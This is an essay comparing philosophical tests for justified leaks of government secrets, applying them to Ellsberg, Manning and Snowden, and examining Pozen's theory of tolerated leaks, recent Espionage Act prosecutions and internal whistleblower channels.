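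A program can meet the first condition without being illegal. Manning's files included a count of military and civilian deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan. Keeping the count was not wrong, but the White House had denied having it.

Delmas treats her conditions as constraints, so a disclosure that falls short on one may still be justified. Manning had reported to a superior that the Iraqi police were detaining people for printing literature about government corruption, and he told her to "drop it." But the diplomatic cables she released identified people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence. Delmas thinks this carelessness may count against the justification without defeating it, because the public learned so much. That is too lenient, because the public would have learned almost as much with the names removed, and the people named had no say in the risk.

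Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, thought Walzer's rules suited only normal politics. In *Too Many Leaks* she argued that the Trump administration was attacking the rule of law and that Congress was failing to restrain it. She wrote that in those conditions internal channels weaken, and an official may have to disclose secrets to defend democracy. She did not defend every leak, noting for example that the transcripts of the president's calls with foreign leaders had revealed no gross violation of the law. She also expected the leaking to end when the danger passed.

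Drawing on Walzer's own writing about war, Stanger argued that if a "supreme emergency" could excuse the bombing of Dresden and Hiroshima, it could surely excuse an occasional disclosure. Walzer answered that he had condemned both bombings, and that an official does not need an emergency to justify exposing monstrous conduct. He shared her alarm but wanted her to say what counted as a "true betrayal" of democracy and to judge each disclosure separately.

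Stanger's best point is that Congress may be unwilling to act, but Delmas already makes an exception for cases where official channels are useless. Beyond that, an appeal to emergency mostly lets officials be less careful. It is also easy to abuse, because officials under presidents of either party can convince themselves that the republic is in danger.

### Preventing harm

Ross Bellaby, a political theorist at the University of Sheffield, starts from harm instead of from what voters need to know. He draws on the just-war tradition, a body of thought about when a war is morally permissible. Bellaby (2019), in *Too Many Secrets?*, uses five of its principles to decide what intelligence agencies may hide:

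- **Just cause.** Secrecy must protect the political community from a threat. The community includes its moral and legal norms as well as the state.
- **Legitimate authority.** An independent body of experts and representatives of society should approve the secrecy, because politicians who join the circle of secrecy escape public scrutiny themselves.
- **Last resort.** The agency has to argue for keeping information secret. Outsiders do not have to argue for its release.
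- **Proportionality.** The calculation must include every kind of harm, not only threats to national security.
- **Discrimination.** People have different claims to be told, depending on how an operation affected them. The agency should find and inform people who do not know that an operation involved them.

These principles apply to agencies. *The ethics of whistleblowing* (Bellaby, 2017) sets out a similar test for officials who are thinking of disclosing a secret. First, the agency must be doing unjustified harm. Intelligence agencies may keep secrets because they protect the community, so an agency that harms people without justification loses the moral basis for its secrecy. The state has authority only as the community's representative, and when the state causes the harm, an insider who has seen it may act for the community instead. She must then weigh the harm of disclosure and the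 benefits of continued secrecy against the harm the agency is doing and the benefits of exposing it. Finally, she should choose the least harmful remedy likely to work. A single bad operation usually calls for an internal report, whereas a program that affects much of the population may call for telling the public, with dangerous details removed.

Bellaby also argues that an official can have a duty to disclose, and can deserve blame for keeping quiet. The duty is stronger for senior people, who can see more and do more. In the CIA's torture of terrorism suspects, he blames managers more than interrogators, because interrogators sometimes reported that prisoners were cooperating and headquarters ordered them to continue. A serious threat of retaliation can reduce the duty to a right, unless the harm is extreme. Bellaby cites a survey of whistleblowers in which 69 percent had lost their jobs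 or been forced to retire, and 84 percent reported anxiety or depression.

The claim about authority is the weak part of this test. An insider who sees a harm may not know what the secrecy protects, and Bellaby concedes that agencies divide up information so that few people see the whole. An interrogator who watches torture knows enough to condemn it, but an analyst who dislikes a surveillance program may not know what it has prevented. Bellaby also tilts the comparison toward disclosure. He counts in favor of secrecy only the benefits connected with protecting people, but counts against it even the side effects of the agency's conduct.

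### What "public interest" can mean

Many laws and philosophers treat a disclosure as justified if it serves the public interest, but they rarely define "public interest". *The Feasibility of a Public Interest Defense for Whistleblowing* (Boot, 2019) examines four definitions.

On the *aggregative* account, which Boot finds in Jeremy Bentham, the public interest is the sum of everyone's private interests. A policy could then serve the public interest by sacrificing a minority to a majority. Majorities can also be inconsistent. Suppose three voters rank three policies:

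| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | A | B | C |
| Michael | B | C | A |
| Molly | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whichever policy the government picks, a majority prefers another.

On the *procedural* account, the public interest is whatever a fair democratic process produces. Boot objects that a fair process can produce a bad result, and that people cannot aim at the public interest in a debate if it doesn't exist until the debate is over. This account would be especially unhelpful for secret programs, since the public has not debated them. The *unitary* account, which Boot traces to Aristotle, holds that what is truly good for each person is also good for the community. Boot thinks modern societies disagree too much about the good life for this account to work.

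Boot prefers a *civic* account, based on the work of the philosopher Brian Barry. A motorist and a parent may disagree about a speed limit because of their different roles, and one person can occupy both. But everyone is also a member of the public, and Boot argues that in this role people share an interest in the conditions that let each of them plan and pursue a life, such as human rights, the rule of law, the separation of powers and political accountability. His later definition, in *The Public Interest* (Boot 2024), refers instead to opportunities to pursue the permissible ends that people share as equal members of the public.

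Boot gives more weight to more fundamental conditions, and so ranks security above privacy, because people must be alive to pursue anything else. If a disclosure would damage security about as much as it would help privacy, the official should keep the secret. If it would help privacy greatly and damage security only slightly, she may disclose it, provided she does so as a last resort and minimizes the harm. Boot designed this test for a defense in court, but it can also serve as a moral test. It allows for honest mistakes, since the official needs only a reasonable belief that she is exposing grave wrongdoing and that the benefits outweigh the harm. It does not protect someone who releases files to impress friends, even if the release happens to do some good.

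Sagar objects that there is no common scale for weighing security against accountability. Boot replies that judges already weigh free speech against the harms of hate speech. But a judge hears both sides, so the comparison is less reassuring about an official deciding alone. Boot's ranking rules out some bad arguments, such as appeals to the private interests of a powerful industry, but an official can't use it to estimate how much damage a disclosure will do.

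### The tests compared

| Test | Must the program be illegal? | Must lawful channels be tried first? | How much harm is allowed? | Must the source be named? | Who judges afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagar | It must be an abuse of public authority; illegality alone is not enough | The source must use the least drastic means | No disproportionate threat to public safety | Yes | The public, while the law still forbids disclosure |
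| Walzer | No, if citizens should have debated it and the mission did not need secrecy | Yes, by trying to persuade a superior | None to Americans in the field | Yes, with a possible exception in an emergency | Citizens who are paying attention; courts set the punishment |
| Delmas | No, if citizens ought to know about it | Usually, unless they would be useless | Whatever remains after serious precautions | No | Courts should hear the source's justification |
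| Bellaby | No, but it must cause unjustified harm | No fixed order; the source picks the least harmful remedy likely to work | Less than the disclosure prevents | No such condition | No particular judge |
| Boot | No, but the source must reasonably believe it is grave wrongdoing | Yes, unless they are useless, dangerous or too slow | Less than the public gains; secrecy wins a tie | No such condition | A judge |

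### Whether the source must come forward

Sagar and Walzer want sources to name themselves because anonymity hides motives. A source who names herself also loses her access to secrets and cannot go on leaking, so Walzer describes going public as "a kind of principled resignation." The demand has roots in civil disobedience. Martin Luther King Jr. wanted people who broke unjust laws to do so openly and accept the penalty.

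The exposure of Valerie Plame shows how much motive can matter. Her husband, Joseph Wilson, had gone to Niger and found no evidence that Iraq had bought uranium there. Senior officials in the Bush administration then told reporters that Plame worked for the CIA. Delmas considers this unjustifiable because the officials endangered her life to discredit her husband. Readers would have understood the story very differently if they had known who the sources were and why they were talking.

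But a source who comes forward risks going to prison and losing her career, so most stay anonymous. "Deep Throat," the FBI official who helped *The Washington Post* investigate Watergate, hid his identity for over thirty years. The activists who burgled an FBI office and exposed the bureau's spying on dissidents hid theirs for forty years. Delmas thinks risks like these justify anonymity. She adds that a disclosure to the public is already a public appeal, and that a source can show sincerity in other ways, as Snowden did by accepting exile. Boot thinks motives matter little. Deep Throat may have resented missing a promotion, but exposing Watergate still served the public.

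Boot's argument works well for documents. If journalists can confirm that a memorandum is genuine, readers can judge what it reveals without knowing who supplied it. Knowing the source matters more when she offers only her own account, or a few documents out of many, because she may have left out whatever didn't suit her. A reporter who knows the source can allow for this, but readers then have to trust the reporter.

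Even Walzer does not think leakers must always name themselves. In *Too Many Leaks*, he discussed an anonymous 2018 *New York Times* article by an official who claimed to be resisting President Trump from inside the administration. He wrote that he would have excused the anonymity if he had believed the author was saving the republic. It seems best to treat a name as evidence of good faith, which other evidence can replace, rather than a requirement for every justified source.

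### The Pentagon Papers under each test

Ellsberg does well under Sagar's conditions. The Pentagon Papers showed officials preparing to widen a war while telling voters otherwise, and the evidence was the government's own history. On harm, Shafer quotes Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case in the Supreme Court and wrote in 1989 that he had "never seen any trace of a threat to the national security" from publication. Ellsberg hid while he distributed copies but then surrendered and stood trial. He has the most trouble with the requirement to use the least drastic means, because he copied 7,000 pages when a few documents would have proved some of the lies. He can answer that only a long record could show several presidents misleading the country, and that he kept the diplomatic volumes from the press.

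Ellsberg also meets Walzer's tests. He had gone to Kissinger and two senators first, and the material was too old to put troops in obvious danger. Walzer thinks most Americans have come to believe Ellsberg did the right thing. Sheehan reportedly copied the papers without Ellsberg's permission, so Ellsberg did not fully control their release. But Walzer asks only that sources choose people they can reasonably trust, and a *Times* reporter was a reasonable choice.

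Delmas says the Pentagon Papers exposed American war crimes. Their disclosure would pass her test even without that claim, because citizens ought to know that their government misled them about going to war. Ellsberg also meets her other conditions, since he tried lawful routes first and held back what he thought most dangerous.

Ellsberg's case is less straightforward under Bellaby's test, because the study was a history and publishing it could not undo a decision made in 1965. He has to argue that the war was still killing people and that the truth might help to end it. Publishing would prevent harm less directly than exposing a prison where torture is going on. But if the argument succeeds, he may have had a duty to publish, because so many deaths would outweigh even a long prison sentence for him.

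Boot's test depends on what Ellsberg could reasonably believe in 1971. Officials had weakened political accountability and the separation of powers by misleading Congress about the Tonkin Gulf. Justice White expected publication to do substantial damage. Even if White had been right, Ellsberg had good grounds for believing the benefits were greater, because he had read the whole study and removed the part he thought most sensitive. Stanger's argument also applies to Ellsberg, since Fulbright had the papers for more than a year and did not use them.

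### Where the tests split on Snowden

Sagar concludes in *Against Moral Absolutism* that Snowden's disclosures were unjustified, because Snowden and the journalist Glenn Greenwald treated privacy and transparency as overriding everything else. Scheuerman's *Response to "Against Moral Absolutism"* accuses Sagar of caricaturing Snowden and barely mentioning what Snowden said.

Shafer applied Sagar's five conditions to Snowden's case. Snowden's evidence was excellent, but all three branches of government had approved the NSA's mass surveillance, so Shafer did not think it counted as an abuse of power. Snowden had also taken far too many files, though *The Guardian* had published only about 1 percent of the 58,000 it received. He had given his name but fled to Russia. Shafer took this as evidence that the conditions are too strict. By then a federal judge had found some of the practices unconstitutional,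 and nearly half the House of Representatives had voted to stop funding some of them.

Delmas and Bellaby both defend Snowden. Delmas accepts that Snowden did not try to go through his superiors, but points out that four earlier NSA employees had used lawful channels and suffered for it. She also praises him for letting experienced journalists edit the material. Bellaby considers the legality of the surveillance unclear and bases his defense on the harm to privacy, since the NSA was collecting intimate information about people who had done nothing to deserve it. He thinks the public was the right audience because so many people were affected and the overseers had already approved the surveillance.

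Sagar and Delmas disagree largely about approval given in secret. Sagar takes it to mean that there was no abuse to expose, but Delmas thinks it does not settle the matter, because the public still did not know that the program existed. She is right about the collection of Americans' telephone records, which voters had no reason to suspect.

Her argument does not cover everything Snowden released. Walzer approves of Snowden's choice of American and British newspapers but not of his decision to share information with the *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong. Snowden also revealed operations against targets in mainland China. Bellaby's defense doesn't cover those disclosures either, because he thinks narrower surveillance should be disclosed to a narrower audience. Snowden's disclosures should therefore be judged separately, since exposing one program can be justified even when exposing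 another from the same files is not.

### A secret policy that is lawful but contested

The U.S. government keeps secret the criteria for its no-fly list. Delmas notes that anyone who shares a name with a person on the list, even a child, can come under suspicion. Suppose the courts have upheld the criteria and congressional committees have seen them, but an official thinks they are unfair and sends them to a newspaper.

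Sagar would condemn the disclosure, because nobody has abused any authority. Stanger's argument wouldn't justify it either, because the policy doesn't betray democracy. Walzer would want to know whether terrorists could use the criteria to stay off the list. Bellaby's judgment would depend largely on how many innocent people the policy harms and how badly. If there were only a few mistakes, he would want the official to report them internally.

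Delmas would probably approve, provided the official had tried lawful channels or had reason to think them useless. Boot might approve too. He argues that the public should know about a policy that affects fundamental rights even when reasonable people disagree about its merits, because secrecy prevents them from debating it. He adds that a government can often publish the outline of a policy and keep the details secret. An official could likewise reveal how much evidence the government requires before it lists someone, but not which behavior attracts its attention.

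Bellaby objects that Delmas gives no way to separate what the public ought to know from everything else, and that her view therefore leads toward full transparency. He has a point, because the analyst who exposed the CIA's sabotage could also say that citizens ought to debate the risk of war. Walzer's concern with the needs of the mission provides much of the limit that Delmas's view lacks. A no-fly list can work under a published standard of evidence, as the criminal law does, but sabotage fails once the target knows about it.

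Some programs would still work if the public knew about them, but less well. Someone then has to decide how much effectiveness is worth giving up so that voters can debate the program, and an official who discloses it makes that decision for them.

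## The view that leaks are an ordinary tool of government

The tests for justified disclosure fit someone like Ellsberg, who acted alone and against his superiors' wishes. But reporters and officials have long agreed that most leaks come from senior people, often in the White House, who want to promote a policy, hurt a rival or correct a story. David Pozen, a Columbia law professor who had worked at the State Department, argued in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) that the executive branch tolerates these leaks because it benefits from them. He based the argument on about two dozen interviews, mainly with government lawyers, and on records requests to a dozen agencies. If he is right, the disclosures that are supposed to restrain the executive also help it govern.

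### Many leaks, few prosecutions

The best survey evidence dates from the mid-1980s, when researchers at Harvard's Kennedy School sent a questionnaire to hundreds of current and former senior officials. About half replied, and 42 percent of those said they had at least once thought it appropriate to leak to the press. The researchers suspected that the true share was higher. They did not ask specifically about classified information, so the figure doesn't show how many officials had broken the law. A Senate committee counted 147 disclosures of classified information in eight newspapers in the first half of 1986.

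Between 1917, when Congress passed the Espionage Act, and 2013, the government prosecuted about a dozen people for leaking to the press. Pozen puts the indictment rate below 0.3 percent, even counting only leaks that intelligence agencies had reported to the Justice Department or that officials had documented publicly.

The usual explanation for why leakers are rarely prosecuted is that they are hard to catch and that trials would expose more secrets. Pozen agrees that both problems are real but thinks officials could do far more if they wanted to. The reporter always knows who the source is, but since 1970 the Justice Department's own rules had made subpoenas to reporters a last resort. Even so, the FBI identified suspects in 14 of the 26 leak cases it opened between 2005 and 2009. A 1980 law lets judges protect classified evidence during a trial. When prosecutors first used it in a leak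 case, against Samuel Morison in 1985, they won on every count.

Pozen's best evidence concerns penalties that require no trial. An agency can reprimand or dismiss an employee without a jury and with little publicity, so the risks of a public trial can't explain why an agency would fail to reprimand anyone. Yet the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Departments of Energy, State and the Treasury found no record of ever having punished a suspected press leaker. Most agencies also rarely reported leaks to the Justice Department, which received reports mainly from the CIA and the NSA. The agencies' searches for records were incomplete, and several agencies, including the FBI, had not answered when Pozen published.

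Presidents have also backed away from stricter enforcement. Ronald Reagan tried to make officials take polygraph tests and report their contacts with journalists. George Shultz, his secretary of state, announced that nobody in his department would take a polygraph, and the White House dropped the plan after three weeks. In 2000 Bill Clinton vetoed a bill that would have made it a crime to knowingly disclose any classified information. He said the bill might discourage officials from giving legitimate press briefings.

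### Why plants need real leaks

Part of Pozen's explanation is that presidents rely on plants, the disclosures they have secretly approved. He gives the example of the CIA's classified drone strikes in Yemen. Unnamed officials told reporters about the program and said that Yemen's government had consented. If the White House approved those conversations, it defended the strikes to Americans without officially revealing Yemen's role, a disclosure that could have caused trouble for Yemen's leaders at home. It could also keep refusing requests for documents, because under freedom-of-information law only an official acknowledgment ends the government's right to neither confirm nor deny that records exist.

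The advantage disappears if everyone knows who is talking. The argument runs as follows:

1. A plant is useful because the president can plausibly deny having approved it.
2. The denial is plausible only if officials often disclose secrets without approval.
3. Suppose the government prosecuted a dozen leakers a year. It would spare the sources the president had approved, and other officials would become afraid to talk.
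4. Readers would then assume that most unattributed stories came from the White House, and reporters who printed them would look like its mouthpieces.
5. A president therefore has reason to tolerate leaking in general, even while hating particular leaks.

As a hypothetical example, if the White House planted 60 of every 100 unattributed stories, a foreign government that guessed the White House was behind one of them would have a 60 percent chance of being right. If prosecutions then deterred the sources of 30 of the other 40 stories, 60 of the remaining 70 would be plants, and the chance would rise to about 86 percent. Pozen loosely compares the mixture of plants and other leaks to the way tennis players vary their serves so that opponents cannot predict them.

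### Pleaks

Many disclosures are neither clearly approved nor clearly forbidden, and Pozen calls these "pleaks." An agency's leaders may let an official talk to a reporter about a subject without checking what she plans to say. A White House aide may mention his current project in conversation without asking permission. The classification rules barely address which senior officials may release a secret to a reporter.

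Pozen proposes placing such disclosures on a scale according to how close the speaker is to the president, how well the disclosure fits the president's wishes, and how likely the president would be to let this official release it in this way. Anything the president deliberately discloses is a plant. Manning's and Snowden's disclosures score close to zero on all three measures. A secretary of state who briefs a columnist falls somewhere in between. She may be fighting the Pentagon over a policy, but she has the power to declassify her department's information and has a good idea of what would do harm.

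Pleaks, disclosures that fall between authorized plants and unauthorized leaks, make leak investigations dangerous for the officials who would order them. Investigators can't tell at the outset whether anyone approved a disclosure, and the source may turn out to be a cabinet secretary. In the inquiry into the exposure of Valerie Plame, the special prosecutor, Patrick Fitzgerald, had the full powers of the attorney general and used them to subpoena reporters. Judith Miller of *The New York Times* spent 85 days in jail, and a jury convicted the vice president's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, of perjury and obstruction of justice. Pozen thinks that energetic enforcement would look like this, and that this is why senior officials do not want it.

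### Discipline without prosecutors

Senior officials who disclose too much are punished, but usually informally. Colleagues may shame them, stop inviting them to meetings or push them into obscure jobs, which hurts people whose influence depends on access. Rahm Emanuel, Barack Obama's first chief of staff, reportedly summoned suspected leakers, occasionally including cabinet secretaries, and shouted at them. A former State Department official told Pozen that he lost his place at White House strategy sessions after a colleague accused him of leaking about Africa policy.

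They don't work on someone like Manning, an Army private who attended no such meetings. According to Pozen, senior officials may in practice leak if they avoid causing serious harm or undermining the president's agenda, while junior employees may not disclose anything. Senior officials are also better protected from prosecution. The Justice Department seldom opens a leak case unless the affected agency asks it to, and political appointees in many agencies can block the request.

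This is a bad arrangement for exposing wrongdoing. Stephen Hess, whose 1984 classification of leaks Pozen uses, thought that career employees were mostly the ones who leaked to reveal an abuse. The people most likely to report a crime therefore get the least protection, while the most goes to those who are usually pursuing a policy or a rivalry.

### Leaks and trust in the executive

Pozen also thinks leaks make the public more willing to trust presidents with secret powers. Other legal scholars had argued that presidents gain power over time by accepting limits on it, such as independent inspectors general, because the limits reassure voters and Congress. A reputation for leaking could have the same effect, because people who expect scandals to come out will worry less about what they cannot see. Without leaks, they would know only that the executive had made more than 95 million classification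 decisions in a year.

Individual leaks damage presidents, and Pozen has no way to measure whether the long-term gain is greater. In *Creaky Leviathan*, a reply to Pozen, Sagar points out that trust in government has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century, arguably in part because of disclosures about Vietnam, the Iran-Contra affair and Iraq. He doesn't claim this proves that leaks have harmed the executive on balance, but it is enough to make the claim of a long-term gain the weakest part of Pozen's theory.

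### Sagar's reply

Sagar accepts that plants and pleaks serve the executive, but he doubts that the executive has any interest in letting real leaks go unpunished, especially those that expose the NSA's methods.

Sagar first questions how well real leaks disguise planted ones. Readers who follow politics closely can ask whose interests a story serves. Senator John McCain and the columnist Charles Krauthammer, among others, had good reasons to conclude that the drone stories came from the White House. If experts can usually guess the source, the president gains little by tolerating a damaging leak. Sagar adds that a plant may not be illegal when the source has the power to declassify, which would leave fewer unpunished crimes to explain.

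Sagar then explains why he thinks the government does so little about leaks. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, sources would go to publishers abroad, who have less reason to heed American officials. Researchers distrust polygraphs. The press treats any attempt to enforce the law against journalists as an attack on the First Amendment. In 2012 the Associated Press published details of an al-Qaeda bomb plot after the White House had asked it to hold the story. When the Justice Department later seized the agency's phone records, the newspaper industry condemned the seizure but did not criticize the story, which in his view was not even presented as exposing wrongdoing. Sagar compares the Justice Department to a guard dog that has stopped biting trespassers because its owner kicks it when it does. He attributes journalists' influence to many Americans' deep distrust of state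 secrecy.

Sagar has the better explanation of leaks by junior employees. Pozen concedes that informal discipline has little effect on these employees, and the CIA and NSA, which their disclosures hurt most, do ask for prosecutions. But Sagar doesn't explain why the State Department and the Treasury apparently never even reprimanded anyone. He says activists protest when agencies punish people who call themselves whistleblowers. That may be true in famous cases, but most reprimands would attract no attention, and civil-liberties groups have long accepted that agencies may dismiss leakers. It seems likely that senior officials choose to tolerate one another's pleaks but have failed to stop people like Snowden.

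### What this means for leaks as a check

If most disclosures come from competing senior officials, the public will mainly learn about what those officials disagree on. A general who loses an argument over troop numbers has a reason to call a reporter. When departments agree on a program, or only a handful of people know about it, rivalry gives no official a reason to reveal it. Frequent leaks are therefore weak evidence that the government is hiding nothing worse.

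Officials can also use leaks to mislead. Before the invasion of Iraq, Miller reported false claims about Iraqi weapons that she had received from White House sources. Sagar notes that selective disclosures also helped lead the country into Vietnam. Pozen replies that a slanted disclosure often provokes another official to correct it, so even selfish sources eventually inform the public. This works when a rival knows the facts and speaks up in time, but it helped little in 2003.

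In Sagar's view, leaks do not require the executive's permission, but they do depend on obstacles to finding leakers, and those obstacles could weaken. Fewer secrets would come out if computers made sources easy to identify, or if voters stopped objecting when the government seized reporters' records.

Neither writer thinks the total good and harm of leaks can be added up. Sagar concludes that each disclosure has to be judged separately, using moral thresholds like his own. This is sensible advice for judging a source, but it doesn't establish whether a country can rely on sources to come forward when it needs them.

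### Prosecutions since 2013

When Pozen wrote, Obama's administration had brought eight of the eleven leak cases on the usual list. He suspected that the White House had stayed unusually far out of such cases because Democrats had accused George W. Bush of politicizing the Justice Department. As a result, he thought, it had not sent prosecutors the customary signals to hold back. He predicted that the increase would fade as its drawbacks for presidents became clear, though he warned that he might be wrong because of new technology.

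The table counts people charged over disclosures to the press or to WikiLeaks. The figures for Donald Trump's two terms are minimums and include only people charged under the Espionage Act.

| Period | People charged | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| 1917–2008 | 3 cases on the usual list | Ellsberg (with Russo), Morison, Lawrence Franklin |
| Obama, to October 2013 | 8 | Leibowitz, Drake, Manning, Kim, Sterling, Kiriakou, Sachtleben, Snowden |
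| Trump, first term | At least 5 | Winner, Albury, Schulte, Hale, Frese |
| Biden | No prominent case | |
| Trump, second term, to October 2026 | At least 4 | Perez-Lugones, Williams, Comey, Brinksman |

Franklin, a Pentagon official, is a doubtful entry in the count because he gave his information to lobbyists. The best-known defendants under Joe Biden, Jack Teixeira and Asif Rahman, disclosed documents that spread through online chat groups. Nobody knows how many leaks occurred in any of these periods, so the counts do not show how likely a leaker was to face charges.

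Pozen was right that the increase in leak prosecutions under Obama would not last, and senior officials continued to receive lenient treatment. David Petraeus, a former CIA director who had shared classified notebooks with his biographer, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor in 2015 and received probation. James Cartwright, a retired general, admitted lying to the FBI about his conversations with reporters, and Obama pardoned him before sentencing. But prosecutions rose again under Trump. His first administration also charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, under the Espionage Act for obtaining and publishing secrets, a step earlier administrations had avoided. Assange pleaded guilty to one count in 2024.

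Two other recent prosecutions do not involve the press. In October 2025 a grand jury indicted John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, for keeping classified material and sending diary-like notes to two relatives. Nathan Laatsch, a computer specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency, was arrested in May 2025 on a charge of trying to pass secrets to a foreign government.

### Reporters' records

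The Justice Department has also loosened its rules on investigating reporters. Biden's attorney general, Merrick Garland, had banned prosecutors from seeking journalists' records in most leak investigations. His successor, Pam Bondi, withdrew the ban in April 2025, which let prosecutors again use subpoenas and search warrants with approval from senior officials. In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone and laptops. They were investigating Aurelio Perez-Lugones, a government contractor whom prosecutors then charged with giving classified information to a reporter.

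Pozen had cited the older restrictions as evidence that the government did not really want to find leakers. As far as he knew, no president or attorney general had even considered loosening them. Bondi's decision removes that evidence for the present administration. It also increases the risk mainly for real leakers, since officials who plant stories have little to fear from an investigation their superiors control.

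### The charges against Comey and Brinksman

On October 5, 2026, prosecutors charged James Comey, whom Trump had dismissed as FBI director in 2017, with two counts under the Espionage Act over a disclosure to *The New York Times* exactly ten years earlier. Comey denies the charges. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026), his lawyers say that someone else passed on the information, and that inquiries in 2017 and 2019 both concluded that no charges were warranted.

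Prosecutors filed the charges without going to a grand jury, just before the time limit ran out. Law360's *DOJ's New Comey Case May Get Stuck In Procedural Weeds* cites experts who say it is an "open legal question" whether this can keep the case alive. Comey asked the court to dismiss the case, and Judge Trevor McFadden unsealed it on October 26. *Judge grills Comey lawyers on dismissal bid* (Deese, 2026) reports that at a hearing four days later, the judge questioned the defense closely about its request, and the prosecution said that later conduct by Comey might bring the case within the time limit.

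If the allegation is true, the disclosure was close to a pleak, because Comey was running the FBI at the time and Pozen's examples include disclosures that an agency's leaders allow without clearing them with the White House.

Ian Brinksman's case is more conventional. The FBI arrested Brinksman, who worked for a CIA contractor, on October 23 after a referral from the agency, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). Prosecutors say he opened five classified reports he did not need for his work and shared their contents with a journalist. The resulting articles about Israel and the war on Iran appeared in Aída Chávez's newsletter, *Capital & Empire*, according to *DOJ Accuses CIA Contractor Of Leaking To Anti-Imperialist Substack* (Gosztola, 2026). The government wanted to hold him until trial,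 but Judge Anthony Trenga upheld an order releasing him, Gosztola reported on October 30 in *CIA Contractor Facing Espionage Act Charge Is Out On Bail* (2026).

The evidence against Brinksman suggests that one of Sagar's obstacles is already weakening. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *CIA contractor charged with leaking classified reports to journalist* (2026), investigators found that at most six people had visited the newsletter from his workplace, and identified only Brinksman among them as having opened all five reports and all five articles. A comparison like this requires no testimony from a reporter, but it works much better against people who read secrets on a monitored computer network than against a cabinet secretary who hears them in a meeting.

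### An end to tolerance, or selective enforcement

Brinksman's prosecution is weak evidence of favoritism. Intelligence agencies have always pressed for charges against junior people who disclose agency reports, and most administrations would probably have brought this case.

Comey's case is different. It is the administration's third attempt to charge him, according to Law360's *DOJ Tries For Third Case Against Comey, Alleging Doc Leak*, and Trump publicly urged Bondi to prosecute him in September 2025. An administration that wanted to punish senior leakers in general would probably start with recent disclosures by people still in office. Pursuing a decade-old allegation against a prominent opponent of the president looks much more like singling him out. The government can correctly answer that a former FBI director deserves no special protection, but that answer would be more persuasive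 if current officials faced the same scrutiny.

The permissive arrangement is therefore probably not ending. At least four Espionage Act cases in under two years is a small number if officials still leak as often as they did in the 1980s. But senior officials can no longer count on protection once they have lost power and fallen out of favor. The old tolerance makes this possible, because when a large share of senior officials have broken a rule and almost none have faced charges, a president who wants to use the law against an enemy has many possible targets.

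Pozen expected such prosecutions to be self-correcting, because a president who punishes leaks while planting stories looks like a hypocrite and loses credibility. But losing credibility does real harm only to a president who needs people outside his own party to believe him.

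## Whether lawful channels make illegal disclosure unnecessary

Feaver, Walzer and Delmas all expect an official to try lawful channels before going to a newspaper. The Claremont Review of Books reads Sagar's demand for the least drastic means as also requiring an official to exhaust every channel inside the government first. They disagree about how often those channels work. Feaver thinks an official will rarely find all of them closed. If Delmas is right about Snowden, they are usually closed to anyone who objects to a program the overseers have already approved.

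| Channel | What it can learn without the executive's help | What it may tell the public | What protects the person who reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors general | Little, because they need the agency's records | Unclassified findings | A ban on retaliation, which the agency itself enforces |
| "Urgent concern" complaints | What the complainant knows | Nothing directly, since they go to Congress | The same ban |
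| Congressional intelligence committees | What witnesses bring them | Nothing classified, unless the committee or the full chamber votes to release it | The same ban, since 2014 |
| Courts | What the person suing can prove | Their rulings, unless classified | Very little, because employees mostly cannot sue over retaliation |
| Freedom-of-information requests | Nothing | Whatever the agency releases | Does not apply, because outsiders make the requests |

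### What inspectors general can see

An inspector general works inside an agency, investigates it, and reports to both its head and Congress. In 2010 Congress created one for the whole intelligence community, covering programs under the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the 18 intelligence agencies. The statute, *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* in the U.S. Code (2021), gives this official access to all relevant records, and an agency cannot refuse simply because a record is highly classified. But the inspector general cannot subpoena a government agency. The director can also stop any inquiry to protect "vital national security interests", but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

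This access is weaker in practice. According to the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026), the office has no technical means of accessing most agency records. It often has to request them from a unit that the subject of the investigation may run, which creates "opportunities for concealment or obstruction."

The office completed 11 investigations between October 2025 and March 2026 and substantiated the allegations in two. In one, a contractor had helped others obtain fraudulent professional certificates. In the other, an employee had used a top-secret computer system to promote a private business. The classified version of the report may include more serious cases, but an inspector general is best at handling cases like these two, in which the rule is clear and one person broke it. The Knight First Amendment Institute argues that internal channels suit isolated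 abuses much better than unlawful policies. An employee who reports a whole program as illegal is asking the inspector general to contradict the agency's lawyers, and the inspector general can only recommend a change.

The same office also keeps track of leak investigations across the intelligence agencies, which may discourage a nervous employee from calling its hotline.

### The "urgent concern" procedure

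Since 1998 intelligence employees and contractors have had a legal route to Congress for an "urgent concern." The term covers a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, and retaliation for reporting either. It excludes differences of opinion about policy. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, a history written for Congress's research service, sets out the steps:

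1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible.
2. If it is, the inspector general sends it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees.
3. If the inspector general finds it not credible or reports it inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow the head's instructions on protecting secrets.

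No court can review how officials handle a complaint.

The procedure's most famous use came in August 2019, when an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general, found the complaint urgent and credible. The acting director did not forward it. White House lawyers had told him that executive privilege, the president's right to keep some communications confidential, covered much of the complaint. The Justice Department then advised that the law did not require him to forward it, because a president's call to a foreign leader was not an intelligence activity.

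Atkinson used a different clause, which requires the inspector general to tell the committees about an unresolved dispute with the director. On September 9 he informed the House committee that the complaint existed. Reporters learned its substance from anonymous sources. By the end of the month, the White House had released its record of the call and Congress had the complaint. The House impeached Trump that December, and Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020.

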